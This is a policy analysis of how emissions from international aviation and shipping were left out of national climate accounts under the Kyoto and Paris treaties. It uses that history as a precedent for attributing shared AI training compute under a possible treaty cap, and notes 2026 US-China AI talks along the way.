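# International aviation and shipping emissions as a precedent for counting shared AI compute

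## What it means to leave an activity out of national accounts

Under the UN climate treaties, each country counts the greenhouse gases released on its territory and is responsible for the total. Fuel burned on international flights and voyages is the main exception. Governments estimate and report these emissions, but no country includes them in its total. The task of limiting them went instead to two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

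The exception bears on a question in AI governance. Several published proposals would have states limit the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, and others would have a group of states run a large computing centre together. A treaty that did both would have to decide whose share the joint centre's computing counts against. It could give the centre its own allowance, outside every country's share. Whether that would repeat the problem with ships and aircraft depends on exactly what that problem is, which requires some accounting to explain.

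### From a global aim to a national total

The atmosphere responds to the world's combined emissions, but a treaty can only bind states, so negotiators have to turn a global aim into national duties. They start with each country's inventory, a yearly table of its emissions by source. Statisticians usually estimate these emissions rather than measure them directly, multiplying the quantity of an activity by a standard factor. For jet fuel, IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses a factor of 3.16 grams of CO2 per gram of fuel, so a million tonnes of fuel sold appears in the table as 3.16 million tonnes of CO2. The sum of the entries is the national total, the emissions the country is responsible for under the treaty.

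Governments are accountable for their national emissions totals, but how strictly varies by treaty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding numerical limits for industrial countries, while under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each government chooses its own target and reports on its progress. Under both treaties, the national total is the main number that other governments, courts and voters can use to hold a government to account.

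Bunker fuel here means fuel used on international voyages and flights, although the trade uses the term for any fuel sold to ships or aircraft. Whether fuel counts as bunker fuel depends on the journey, not on who owns the ship or aircraft. An airliner flying from Paris to Nice burns fuel that belongs in France's national total, but if it then flies to New York, it burns bunker fuel. Climate Action Tracker's *International Aviation* makes the same distinction. The project, which rates governments' climate targets, assesses domestic flights together with each country's other emissions and international aviation separately.

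The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the parent treaty of both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Under its reporting rule, as set out in UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*, countries should calculate emissions from these fuels, known as bunker emissions, as part of their inventories, but exclude them from their national totals and report them separately. Inventory compilers call such an entry a memo item. It appears below the total in the same document, often with the same precision. Because bunker emissions are outside the totals, the commitments that industrial countries made under the Convention and the Kyoto Protocol do not cover them.

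A hypothetical example shows how this exclusion affects incentives. Suppose a country's national total is 100 million tonnes, including 4 million from domestic flights, and it reports another 6 million from international flights as a memo item. Over the next year, its airlines drop half their domestic services and move the aircraft to longer foreign routes. Domestic flights now emit 2 million tonnes and international flights 11 million. The national total has fallen to 98 million tonnes, so the government can report a two per cent cut, although combined emissions have risen from 106 million tonnes to 109 million. The inventory includes both figures, but the increase in international emissions does not count against the country's target.

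The two agencies that took on the subject are technical regulators. ICAO, based in Montreal, sets common standards for civil aviation, such as those for navigation and aircraft safety. The IMO, in London, does similar work on ship safety and pollution from ships. Member governments have to write both agencies' rules into national law and enforce them. The Kyoto Protocol passed the subject of industrial countries' bunker emissions to the agencies, but neither has a national total, so this did not put the emissions in any account that someone is responsible for. Governments first asked the agencies for help with allocating and controlling these emissions in 1995. Both were still sending reports to the UNFCCC's scientific and technical body for its session in June 2026.

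### How large the excluded emissions are

ATAG's *Aviation and climate change* (2024), a fact sheet from an aviation industry group, puts international flights at 1.3% of global CO2 emissions and domestic flights at 0.7%. These shares depend on which emissions the global total includes. IATA's figure for the whole industry is 874 million tonnes in 2023 and 933 million in 2024. The 2023 figure matches ATAG's combined share of 2.05% only if the world total is near 43 billion tonnes, which is roughly the total with deforestation included. Most climate statistics use the narrower total for fossil fuels and cement, which Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects at 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026. Applying ATAG's split to IATA's 2024 figure gives roughly 590 million tonnes for international flights, or about 1.5% of that narrower total.

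Shipping data are less convenient because the common statistics combine coastal and river traffic with ocean voyages. Gas Strategies' *Buckle up* (2024) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that transport emitted 7.63 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2022, with shipping producing 12% of that. Shipping therefore emitted about 0.9 billion tonnes, or 2.4% of the world's energy-related CO2. International voyages account for most of this, so a reasonable estimate of their share is about 2%.

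Together, the two memo items cover about 3.5% of fossil CO2 emissions, or between 1 and 1.5 billion tonnes a year. Only a handful of countries emit more. The Global Carbon Project projected that emissions from international flights would rise 6.8% in 2025, to above their pre-pandemic level, while those from international shipping stayed flat. It expects global fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026.

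### Why a cap on AI training would need a ledger

Developers train an AI model by having a computer repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the training data or score well on set tasks. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A FLOP is an amount, like a tonne of CO2, while the FLOP per second that chip makers quote is a speed.

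As with emissions, the usual way to get the figure is to multiply. For a run on identical chips,

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time.

If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector could in principle check every input to this calculation at the data centre, but could not tell from the total whose run it was.

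Leaving an activity out of national accounts matters for some kinds of limit and not for others. Suppose a treaty forbids any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. An inspector can apply it by comparing each run with the ceiling, without knowing any country's total. Ten runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in ten different states would all comply, and so would a thousand. The closest thing in existing law is a threshold in the EU's AI Act, which as adopted in 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding that threshold gives the developer extra duties but does not make the training illegal.

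A per-run limit doesn't add up compute across runs, so no run can escape it by being left out of a total. If a computing centre belongs to twelve states, its runs face the same ceiling as any others, and nobody has to work out which state used the compute. A developer might still evade the limit by splitting one large run into several smaller ones and combining the results, or negotiators might exempt a favoured facility.

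A global training cap is a hypothetical treaty limit on the total compute used for AI training worldwide in some period, say 10^28 FLOP a year. To enforce it, negotiators would divide the total into national quotas. Each training run would then have to be recorded and charged to a state's quota, but for many runs the choice of state is open. For example, an American company might train a model in a Norwegian data centre for a Japanese client. The treaty would need an attribution rule to decide which state is charged for a shared or cross-border activity. In this example, a rule based on location would charge Norway, one based on ownership would charge the United States, and one based on use would charge Japan.

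If the rule is badly written, two states may both count the same compute against their quotas, or neither may. Double counting uses up quota too fast, which is unfair to those states but keeps total use below the cap. It is more serious if neither state counts the compute, because total use can then exceed the cap while every state appears to be within its quota.

The bookkeeping reduces to one identity, which holds for tonnes of CO2 as well as for FLOP, as long as no use appears twice:

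**global use = sum of use charged to states + use charged to nobody**

Global use is, by definition, the use charged to states plus the use charged to nobody. This identity limits nothing by itself, but it matters once there is a global cap. Let Q be the cap, S the sum of all national quotas and U the use charged to nobody. If every state stays within its quota, global use is at most S + U. Full compliance therefore guarantees the cap only if U is no larger than Q − S, the part of the cap that negotiators did not allocate. If they allocated all of it, any uncharged use can push the world over the cap without any state being in breach. If they held some back, full compliance keeps global use within the cap as long as U does not exceed that reserve, but the national quotas do not limit U.

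The nearest climate equivalent to Q is the carbon budget, the amount of CO2 the world can still emit before warming passes a given level. This is a physical limit, and no climate treaty contains a Q of this kind. In its 2025 assessment, the Global Carbon Project put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 170 billion tonnes, about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate. A tonne from a container ship uses up as much of that budget as a tonne from a power station. Emissions from international aviation and shipping are the U in the identity, at a billion tonnes a year or more.

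Here, an accountability gap is a quantity that counts towards a global limit but that no state has to answer for if it grows too large. It comes from the last term of the identity, use charged to no state, but such use is a gap only if its growth has no consequences for any state. For example, twelve states that own a joint computing centre could agree that whenever it exceeds its allowance, each of them gives up a twelfth of the excess from its own quota. The centre's ordinary use would still be charged to no state, but there would be no gap, because all twelve governments would have a reason to monitor it. Good measurement does not close a gap. Countries have estimated bunker emissions for decades, and still no state has to answer for their growth.

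This is why a separate allowance for a shared facility deserves scrutiny. Such an allowance is compute that a treaty grants to the facility itself and does not count against any national quota. Negotiators who created one would be deliberately leaving the facility's use out of national accounts, perhaps for good reasons, and would then have to decide who is responsible for it.

### What governments have agreed on AI so far

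There is no binding international cap on AI compute, either per training run or in total. A cap would have little effect without the United States and China, where most of the largest training runs take place, and none of the reported agreements between the two governments so far limits compute. They have agreed to hold a dialogue, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the US government, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

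Presidents Trump and Xi ended their late September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The statements that followed announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text, quoted alongside it in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which would presumably include a treaty with quotas.

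Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), from the same outlet, reported that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

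After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Trump said both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent then announced an understanding that a human must be involved in any major military action. AsiaOne's report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention a limit on compute. On November 28, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

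The measure that comes closest to governing compute across borders is a unilateral US one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, the new restrictions extend to data centres outside China where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The restrictions don't set quotas or record compute use, but they treat computing in a third country as Chinese if the customer is Chinese. Any attribution rule would also have to choose whether to assign compute by the customer's nationality.

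## The eight options for assigning ship and aircraft emissions to countries

Governments had other ways to treat bunker emissions, and they looked at them early. In June 1996 the UNFCCC secretariat produced two papers on the subject at their request. UNFCCC's *Detailed information on electricity trade and international bunker fuels* (1996) describes eight options, once for aircraft and once for ships. A companion paper, UNFCCC's *Methodological issues* (1996), lists questions for judging them. The options are:

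1. No allocation. The emissions remain memo items.
2. Proportional share. Every country adds the same percentage to its national total.
3. Place of fuel sale. The emissions go to the country where the ship or aircraft takes on fuel.
4. Nationality of the carrier. This could mean the country of the transporting company, the country that registers the ship or aircraft, or the country of the operator.
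5. Route of the ship or aircraft. The country of departure or the country of destination counts the journey, or they share it.
6. Route of the passengers or cargo. The choices are the same, but the rule follows the people or goods instead of the vessel.
7. Home country of the passenger or of the cargo's owner.
8. National space. Each country counts whatever ships and aircraft emit within its own territory.

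The companion paper's questions include whether a state could control the emissions assigned to it, whether the data would be precise enough, whether the polluter pays and whether the rule covers every international journey. The secretariat marked the last four options as less practical because they left out some emissions or needed data that nobody collected.

### The options that negotiators dropped

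Negotiators discussed the papers in Geneva in December 1996. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, reported that the United States and New Zealand asked for a shorter list. According to a special report on aviation by the UN's climate science panel, republished by GRID-Arendal, the meeting kept five options and dropped the proportional share, the home-country rule and national space.

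The national space option would assign each country the emissions released in its own waters and airspace. It failed because ships and aircraft burn much of their fuel on or above the high seas, and those emissions would still not be assigned to any country.

The home-country rule failed because of the data it required. Statisticians would have had to match the home country of every passenger, or the owner of every cargo, with the fuel used on the journey, and a cargo can change owners at sea. They had no existing method to adopt, since no other sector assigns emissions to individual people or goods.

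The secretariat had not marked the proportional share as impractical, and the calculation is easy:

charge to a country = world bunker emissions × (its national emissions ÷ all countries' national emissions)

One option would divide ship and aircraft emissions among countries in proportion to their national emissions. In 1990 ships and aircraft each produced about 2% of the world's CO2, so every country would have added roughly 4% to its total. No shipping company could escape this rule by moving its business. But Austria, which has no coast, would add the same percentage as Greece. *Accounting for CO2 Emissions from International Shipping* (Heitmann and Khalilian, 2010) attributes the option's rejection to this kind of unfairness. A country would also get almost no credit for cleaning up its own fleet. If a country with 1% of all national emissions cut a million tonnes from its ships, the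 amount assigned to it would fall by only 10,000 tonnes.

The "no allocation" option stayed on the list, though delegates argued over how prominent to make it. A draft text gave it priority, and Trinidad and Tobago, speaking for the small island states, asked for that language to be deleted. After the EU objected, delegates agreed that the option would be "considered".

### One voyage under each remaining rule

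Suppose a Greek company owns and operates a container ship that flies the flag of Panama. The ship loads Chinese goods in Shanghai, calls at Singapore and unloads in Hamburg. It buys all its fuel in Singapore, which it passes in both directions. It burns 400 tonnes of fuel between Shanghai and Singapore and 1,600 tonnes between Singapore and Hamburg. A tonne of marine fuel produces about 3.15 tonnes of CO2, so the ship emits 1,260 tonnes on the first leg and 5,040 on the second, for a total of 6,300.

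| Rule | Who counts the emissions (tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|
| No allocation | Nobody; Singapore reports 6,300 as a memo item |
| Place of fuel sale | Singapore 6,300 |
| Transporting company | Greece 6,300 |
| Registration | Panama 6,300 |
| Operator | Greece 6,300 |
| Ship's departure | China 1,260; Singapore 5,040 |
| Ship's destination | Singapore 1,260; Germany 5,040 |
| Ship's route, shared equally | China 630; Singapore 3,150; Germany 2,520 |
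| Cargo's departure | China 6,300 |
| Cargo's destination | Germany 6,300 |
| Cargo's route, shared equally | China 3,150; Germany 3,150 |

With their variants, the five remaining options make eleven rules, which between them can assign emissions from the same voyage to five different countries. The result also depends on details. If the Greek company leases the ship to a Danish operator, the operator rule assigns the emissions to Denmark. If the treaty ignores stops made only for fuel, the route rules assign nothing to Singapore, and either split the emissions between China and Germany or assign them all to one of the two.

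### What each rule would add to national totals

Negotiators wanted to know what burden a rule would place on their own country before they agreed to it. CE Delft's *National allocation of international aviation and marine* (2000) was an early attempt to provide this information. It estimated each country's share of aviation and shipping emissions under the eight options but did not assess whether the options were feasible.

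Heitmann and Khalilian did the calculation for shipping with data from 2007. They had no records of ship movements, so they counted the ships of each type and size that a country registered, owned or operated, and assumed average fuel use:

country's emissions = sum over ship types of (number of ships × average yearly fuel use × CO2 per tonne of fuel)

This assumes that a Greek tanker is as busy as any other tanker of its size. Heitmann and Khalilian defend the assumption because 2007 was a good year for sea trade, so almost every ship was busy. Their ship data cover about 32,000 vessels of 1,000 gross tonnes or more, which account for over 70% of the world fleet's fuel use. For the fuel-sale rule, they used International Energy Agency statistics instead.

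Tracking data remove the need for that assumption. Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and speed, and satellites and shore stations picked up almost 900 million of these signals in 2015. A ship's speed and engine details give an estimate of its hourly fuel use, and a commercial register gives its flag, owner and operator. For 2015, this method links 656 million tonnes of CO2 to individual countries. However, about a third of the hours fall in gaps between signals and have to be interpolated.

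The table shows the three countries whose national totals would grow most, in percentage terms, under each rule.

| Rule | 2007, from ship counts and fuel sales (Heitmann and Khalilian) | 2015, from ship tracking and fuel sales |
|---|---|---|
| Place of fuel sale | Gibraltar 817%, Singapore 216%, Netherlands Antilles 128% | Malta 281%, Singapore 232%, Panama 121% |
| Registration | Marshall Islands 36,179%, Liberia 21,874%, Antigua and Barbuda 3,473% | Marshall Islands 51,203%, Liberia 8,143%, Tuvalu 2,450% |
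| Operator | Bermuda 787%, Marshall Islands 189%, Denmark 101% | Marshall Islands 398%, Denmark 108%, Greece 79% |
| Owner | Bermuda 216%, Greece 89%, Gibraltar 74% | Marshall Islands 610%, Greece 105%, Cyprus 79% |

The figures for registration are enormous because the national totals are tiny. In 2007 the Marshall Islands emitted about 87,000 tonnes at home, while the ships on its register emitted 31 million tonnes. Bermuda and Gibraltar are missing from the 2015 column, presumably because it counts many overseas territories as part of the countries they belong to. Counting a territory this way can hide an impossible burden within a larger national total.

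The three countries that give the example ship its flag, owner and fuel would each receive one of the largest shares of emissions under the matching rule. Panama would have taken on 119 million tonnes in 2015 under the registration rule, Greece 79 million under the owner rule and Singapore 141 million under the fuel-sale rule. Under each rule in the table, ten countries would take roughly 70 to 75% of the emissions, but the ten vary by rule. China and the United States would add only about 1% or less to their totals under any of the rules. The countries with the most at stake are mostly small, but because the UN climate talks work by consensus, even a small country can hold up a rule that would multiply its total.

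Assigning emissions to a country has little effect if the country has no emissions target. Heitmann and Khalilian therefore calculated what share of the world's shipping emissions each rule would assign to countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Those countries would have received 58% under the owner rule, 55% under the operator rule, 32% under the fuel sales rule and 22% under the registration rule. When they repeated the calculation for the longer list of countries that made pledges around the 2009 Copenhagen conference, the share was about 80% under every rule except registration, where it was 36%.

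This objection to the registration rule has since weakened, because nearly every country now has a target of some kind under the Paris Agreement. But few of the main flag states could meet a target that included emissions from the ships registered with them. Their domestic emissions are too small for cuts there to compensate, so they would have to buy offset credits or persuade foreign shipowners to burn less fuel.

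Heitmann and Khalilian prefer the operator rule. The operator decides how fast a ship sails and which route it takes, and can pass the cost on to customers or to the owner. But ships last about 25 years, and the owner chooses the engine and decides whether to pay for a better one. The operator rule is therefore better if most emission cuts will come from slower sailing, and the owner rule is better if they will come from new fuels and engines. Deep cuts need new fuels, which favours the owner rule in the long run. Both rules would assign 61% of international shipping emissions in 2015 to the same countries, because those emissions came from ships whose owner, operator and manager shared a country.

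### How the charge could move without any fall in emissions

A company can respond to most of these rules by changing the fact the rule depends on. The fuel-sale rule is the easiest for ships to avoid. Fuel can make up more than half of a ship's operating costs, and companies already shop around for it because prices differ from port to port. If the Netherlands taxed marine fuel to lower its national total, ships could refuel before they reached Rotterdam. The Dutch total would fall, but the ships would emit as much as before.

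Aircraft are less able to do this. The weight of extra fuel makes an aircraft burn more, so long-haul flights usually load only what they need to reach the next airport. On shorter routes, according to the UNFCCC options paper, an aircraft may carry enough fuel for several stops if the price makes that worthwhile.

Under the registration rule, the owner can change the ship's flag. In 2008, more than two thirds of the world's ship tonnage already sailed under a foreign flag, often to avoid rules in the owner's country. Many ships belong to investment vehicles such as limited partnerships, which can also relocate cheaply, and an operator can move its head office.

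This kind of avoidance would do little harm if every country had an equally strict limit, because a tonne that left one national total would count just as much in another. It does harm when emissions move to a country with no limit, or with one so loose that the extra emissions don't affect whether the country meets it. The emissions are then assigned to a government, but the accountability gap remains.

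Heitmann and Khalilian see a partial remedy in maritime law. Once an IMO convention is in force, a country that has ratified it can enforce it on any ship that enters its ports, even one flagged in a country that has not ratified it. Governments could use this power to keep operators from avoiding a standard by reflagging their ships, but it would not stop an operator from moving its office and so shifting its emissions to another country's total.

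Route rules are harder to avoid, because a ship that carries goods to Germany has to arrive somewhere near Germany. The company could add a stop just outside Europe, so that only the short last leg ended in a German port, but a detour takes time and adds port fees. Ships already log their port calls, and port authorities can check the logs. The secretariat marked this option as less practical in 1996 because it required countries to exchange data on every journey and nobody had a method for the calculation. Tracking has since removed much of that difficulty, and the EU later chose a route-based rule for its carbon market. Using earlier regional estimates, Heitmann and Khalilian found that route rules spread shipping emissions more evenly across the world's regions than the other rules they compared.

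### Transit hubs and missing data

Both the fuel-sale rule and the ship-route rule assign large emissions to transit hubs. In 1990, bunker fuels sold in the Netherlands produced emissions equal to about 24% of the country's own CO2 emissions. Much of the cargo that passes through Rotterdam is travelling to or from other countries, so the Netherlands would be responsible for emissions from trade that serves its neighbours. Singapore has the same problem on a larger scale.

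Aviation also has hubs, but the differences between rules are smaller. The 1996 options paper gives estimates of the fuel that scheduled airlines took on in 1993, both by the country where the airline was registered and by the country where it refuelled. France's total is 3.10 million tonnes by registration and 3.06 million by place of refuelling, and the United States' totals are 14.41 and 14.52 million. The United Arab Emirates is the main exception. Its own airlines used 0.30 million tonnes, while all airlines took on 1.38 million there. For most large aviation countries, the choice between these two rules would have made little difference in the 1990s, which suggests that an agreement for aircraft alone might have been easier to reach than one for ships.

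A rule that follows the cargo would avoid assigning these emissions to hubs. In the example, it assigns none to Singapore and all of them to China and Germany, which benefit from the trade. But a container ship carries goods for thousands of customers to many ports, and someone would have to divide its fuel among them. The secretariat found in 1996 that there was no system for collecting this information and no method for converting it into emissions.

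The other rules needed less data, but some countries lacked the data for even the simplest. The fuel-sale rule relies on the same statistics that countries use for their memo items. UNFCCC's *Information on greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and maritime transport* (2005) reports that only 55 of the roughly 100 developing-country submissions the secretariat had processed contained figures for these emissions. Many of the remaining governments could not obtain the fuel data.

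Industrial countries had usable fuel statistics from the start, so missing data alone do not explain why negotiators failed to agree. Those countries had adequate data for the fuel-sale rule, but it assigns emissions to governments with little control over the ships. The owner and operator rules assign emissions to governments with more control, but companies can move to other countries. The cargo rule is the fairest to hubs and the hardest to calculate. Heitmann and Khalilian tested the options for environmental effect, resistance to avoidance and fairness, and found that none met all three criteria. Negotiators never chose one, so the emissions stayed out of national totals.

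### Where domestic ends and international begins

All these rules apply only to emissions already classed as international, and there is more than one way to class them. The Fourth IMO GHG Study (2020) estimates that all shipping, including domestic traffic and fishing, emitted 1,056 million tonnes of CO2 in 2018. The international part is 740 million tonnes if it covers voyages between ports in different countries, or 919 million if it covers all emissions from the types and sizes of ship that usually trade between countries.

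The two methods give different results for ships that make both domestic and international voyages. Suppose the container ship in the example unloads half its cargo in Hamburg and takes the rest along the coast to Bremerhaven, also in Germany. The voyage-based method classes the last leg as domestic, so its emissions count toward Germany's national total. The vessel-based method classes it as international because the ship is ocean-going. Across the world fleet, such differences add up to 179 million tonnes of CO2 a year, about as much as the Netherlands emits.

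Only the voyage-based method matches the UNFCCC's reporting rule, which is also based on the journey. It needs detailed tracking data, and the IMO's previous study, from 2014, sorted ships by type and size instead. The 2015 tracking figures in the table above are based on another test, which treats a ship as domestic if more than 95% of its signals in a year come from one country's waters. Even with a perfect record of every voyage, the result would still depend on political borders. A trip from Rotterdam to Hamburg is international, while the much longer one from Shanghai to Guangzhou is domestic.

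Fuel statistics separate domestic from international journeys in yet another way, because they depend on what the seller records about the buyer's journey. For 2007, Heitmann and Khalilian had two estimates for international shipping: 870 million tonnes based on ship activity and 610 million based on fuel sales. They used the smaller figure for the fuel-sale rule and the larger one for the other rules, so the results differ partly because the totals do. For 2015, the two figures were much closer, at 690 and 662 million tonnes.

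Aviation statistics have the same weakness. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* describes how hard it is to separate fuel for domestic flights from fuel for international ones, and civil use from military use. The 2005 UNFCCC paper calls the split between domestic and international fuel one of the biggest challenges in the estimates, and says that expert reviewers often had to ask governments how they had made the split.

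The choice of method matters when different bodies are responsible for domestic and international emissions. If governments left every ocean-going ship out of their national totals while an international scheme covered only voyages between countries, 179 million tonnes of emissions would fall under neither, based on 2018 figures. If governments counted every voyage between their own ports and the scheme covered every ocean-going ship, the same 179 million tonnes would be counted twice.

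## Kyoto and Paris: reported separately and handed to two UN agencies

When governments met in Kyoto in December 1997 to finish a treaty with binding emission limits, they still had no rule for attributing bunker fuel emissions to countries. Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol requires industrial countries to work on these emissions through ICAO and the IMO. Decision 2/CP.3, which the conference adopted on the same day as the Protocol, keeps the emissions out of national totals.

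### What Article 2.2 asks of governments

Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol binds "the Parties included in Annex I", the Convention's list of industrial countries. China, South Korea, Singapore and Panama were not on that list, so they have no obligations under the article.

The listed countries "shall pursue limitation or reduction" of emissions from bunker fuel. The word "shall" makes this legally binding, but "pursue" means they only have to try. Because limitation is enough, a government could comply while its emissions grew, as long as it worked to slow the growth. The duty covers greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, does not control. For ships and aircraft, these are almost entirely CO2.

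Governments must do this "working through" ICAO and the IMO. Neither agency is a party to the Kyoto Protocol, so the article cannot require either to adopt anything. Industrial countries are also a minority of the members of both.

The same treaty handles national emissions quite differently. UNFCCC's record of the Kyoto conference includes Annex B, which gives every industrial country a number.

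| | National emissions | Bunker emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Industrial countries | Industrial countries |
| What they must do | Stay within a fixed amount | Pursue limitation or reduction |
| Quantity | A percentage of base-year emissions, such as 92 for Germany, 93 for the United States and 110 for Iceland | None |
| Period | 2008 to 2012 | None |
| Consequence of failure | Under later compliance rules, the country loses 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each tonne of excess | None |

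The only follow-up to Article 2.2 is that countries must report periodically to the UNFCCC on what they have done about it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice found the article too imprecise for airlines to rely on in court.

Earlier, the EU and New Zealand had both proposed a provision on bunker fuels that named the two agencies. The EU's version, like a Swiss proposal on aviation, left room for taxing the fuel. A draft that went into the Kyoto conference mentioned an aviation fuel tax, but the next draft dropped the whole paragraph. The paragraph came back on 9 December as part of a compromise, using the word "shall" and no longer mentioning the tax.

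### What decision 2/CP.3 adds

The other half of the compromise, in paragraph 4 of decision 2/CP.3, restates an existing exclusion. The conference "recalls" that under the existing inventory guidelines countries should separately report emissions from fuel "sold to ships or aircraft engaged in international transport". The practice was a few years old by then. A United Nations committee preparing for the Convention's first conference had asked industrial countries to put these emissions in a separate category and leave them out of the total "as far as possible".

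At Switzerland's suggestion, the conference also urged the UNFCCC's scientific and technical body to work further on "the inclusion of these emissions in the overall greenhouse gas inventories". So the governments that confirmed the exclusion expected to revisit it, though they set no deadline.

The exclusion is in a decision, not in the Protocol itself. *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), an internal US government fact sheet, pointed out that the decision belongs to the parties to the Convention and so applies beyond the Protocol. The United States never ratified the Protocol but reported its bunker emissions under the same rule as everyone else. The exclusion also remained in force after Kyoto's targets lapsed.

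### Why negotiators stopped there

The usual explanation for handing these emissions to the two agencies is that there was no rule for attributing them to countries. *Left on the High Seas* (Faber and Rensma, 2008), a study by the consultancy CE Delft for WWF UK, says that negotiators studied ways to allocate the emissions, failed to agree, and called on industrial countries to work through the agencies "instead". The dates are consistent with this explanation, since the shortlist of options was a year old when the Kyoto conference opened and nobody had narrowed it further.

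This explains why the emissions stayed out of national totals, but not why they got no limit of their own. Governments could have capped international aviation or shipping as a whole without deciding which country each tonne belonged to. Faber, Boon and colleagues (2006) worked out such a scheme in *Aviation and maritime transport in a post 2012 climate policy regime*. ICAO or the IMO would take on a cap and run a trading system for airlines or shipping companies, and states would enforce it. The scheme was among the three highest-scoring of the six designs they compared. In 2009 EU ministers proposed that by 2020 aviation emissions should be 10% below their 2005 level and shipping emissions 20% below. The Copenhagen conference that December adopted neither target.

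Fear of losing trade explains more of this. Faber and colleagues argue that if only carriers from industrial countries faced limits, airlines and shipowners from other countries would take over their business and global emissions would not fall. Extending the limits to everyone avoids that problem, but a uniform charge on fuel raises the price of food imports in poor countries and of holidays in countries that depend on tourism. The two groups of governments therefore had economic reasons to resist different versions of a limit.

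Transport hubs had a reason to oppose the fuel-sale rule, but not every limit. In 2002, according to UNFCCC figures, emissions from marine bunker fuel were equal to about 1.2% of national totals across the industrial countries that reported them, but almost 27% in the Netherlands. For aviation, the average was also about 1.2%, but Switzerland's figure was almost 10%. The Netherlands and the rest of the EU said repeatedly that a future climate agreement should include both sectors.

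The oil exporters' general opposition is well documented, but the claim that they had the aviation fuel tax removed from the draft of Article 2.2 rests partly on inference. In the Kyoto talks, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iran, Nigeria, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates asked for ways to assess and compensate for the income that oil producers would lose to climate policy, and a tax on aviation fuel is an obvious example of such a policy. Saudi Arabia also objected to further UNFCCC work on bunker fuels in the following decade.

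The subject went to ICAO and the IMO because they already wrote the rules for aviation and shipping, which are both technical and international industries. New Zealand's proposal had also pointed to them from the start, and sending the subject there was the easiest way to finish a treaty in ten days. As Faber and Rensma describe, the drawback was that the UNFCCC kept the question of which country is responsible, the agencies got the question of what carriers must do, and no forum was really in charge of how much the sectors could emit. Governments were reluctant to accept responsibility for emissions before international measures existed to control them. Meanwhile, at the agencies, they argued over whose carriers the measures could bind.

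### Equal treatment for ships, unequal duties for states

That last argument comes from a clash between two principles. The climate treaties rest on "common but differentiated responsibilities," under which every country shares the problem, but rich countries must do more because they caused more of it and can afford more. Kyoto applied this bluntly, setting limits for industrial countries and none for the rest.

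ICAO and the IMO generally write one rule for everyone. In shipping, under the principle of "no more favourable treatment", a port applies the same standard to every ship that enters, whatever its flag. Poorer IMO members can get technical help to meet a standard, but not a lower standard. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea follows a similar pattern. States should take account of developing countries' economic capacity when they make rules against pollution from land, but the convention's articles on pollution from ships and through the atmosphere have no such clause.

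Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol combined the two principles in a single sentence. It gave a duty to industrial countries alone, but told them to work through agencies that do not distinguish between countries. Many developing countries argued at ICAO and the IMO that any measure binding their carriers would contradict the climate treaties. Industrial countries replied that a measure binding only some carriers would not work.

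For ships, the figures support the industrial countries' practical argument. Faber and Rensma list the ten largest ship registers in 2007, which together held over two thirds of the world's tonnage. Of these, only Greece was on Kyoto's list of industrial countries. A rule covering only ships under industrial countries' flags would have missed most of the fleet from the start, and more shipowners would have changed flag afterwards. But six of the ten largest shipowning countries were industrial countries, and owners from industrial countries controlled over two thirds of the fleet.

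Differentiated responsibility could still apply to shipping, but only if it were based on something other than a ship's flag. Faber and Rensma used R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, to test which measure best tracks a country's wealth. National income accounted for 15% of the variation in registered fleets, 30% in controlled fleets and 75% in the value of trade. They conclude that if duties are to differ, they should differ by route. A ship sailing to Germany would face a stricter rule than one sailing to Kenya, regardless of who owned the ships.

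They instead propose a uniform charge on all ships, with most of the proceeds going to developing countries. This would cover more emissions and be harder to avoid. All ships would be treated equally, and the differentiation between countries would come from how the money is distributed.

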